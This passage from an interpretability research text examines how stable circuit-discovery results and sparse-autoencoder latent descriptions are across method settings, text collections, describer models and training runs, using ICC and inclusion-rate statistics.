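Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the circuit search on the same data with the instruction-tuned Llama model. On the later-year task, one version found a circuit with 10 edges and another found one with 28, with only three edges in common. Their Jaccard index was 0.09, although circuits of these sizes could have reached 0.36. The two circuits reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with disagreement rates of 20% and 19%. If several circuits can explain a behaviour equally well, which Méloux and colleagues call non-identifiability, a larger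 sample can't show which one is right. They note that unstable results are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it, since sampling noise has the same effect.

They also collected 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small while varying several parts of the method at once. Across these circuits, 464 edges appeared at least once. The most common edge was in 91.5% of the circuits, but the published frequency table shows only four edges in more than 80%. These inclusion rates are more informative than any one of the 330 circuits because they distinguish the few edges that remain under most changes of method from those that depend on the settings.

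Results from changing the text collection are harder to interpret. When van der Ben and colleagues scored latents on web text, Wikipedia and computer code, the ICC for simulation was 0.03 in Pythia and 0.16 in Apertus. Some latents may be easier to interpret in one kind of text, but each collection also supplied at most ten new sequences per latent. Redrawing ten sequences from a single collection produced similarly low agreement. Drawing two samples from each collection would separate the two causes. If agreement is much better within collections than between them, the text matters. If it is equally poor, the samples are too small.

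Replacing the model that writes the descriptions had a smaller effect. For detection, the ICC between two such models given the same sequences was 0.75 in Pythia and 0.85 in Apertus. For simulation, it was 0.57 in Pythia and 0.44 in Apertus. Using more sequences would not remove a lasting difference in how the two models describe latents, though averaging over several models might.

Delisle and Tan's comparison of training runs showed that most of the top latents in one SAE may have no close match in another, so a latent can have an inclusion rate of 100% across redraws of the entities and still have no counterpart in another SAE. To claim that the model itself has such a feature, a researcher would need to repeat the search in several SAEs, and the sample size for that claim is the number of SAEs.
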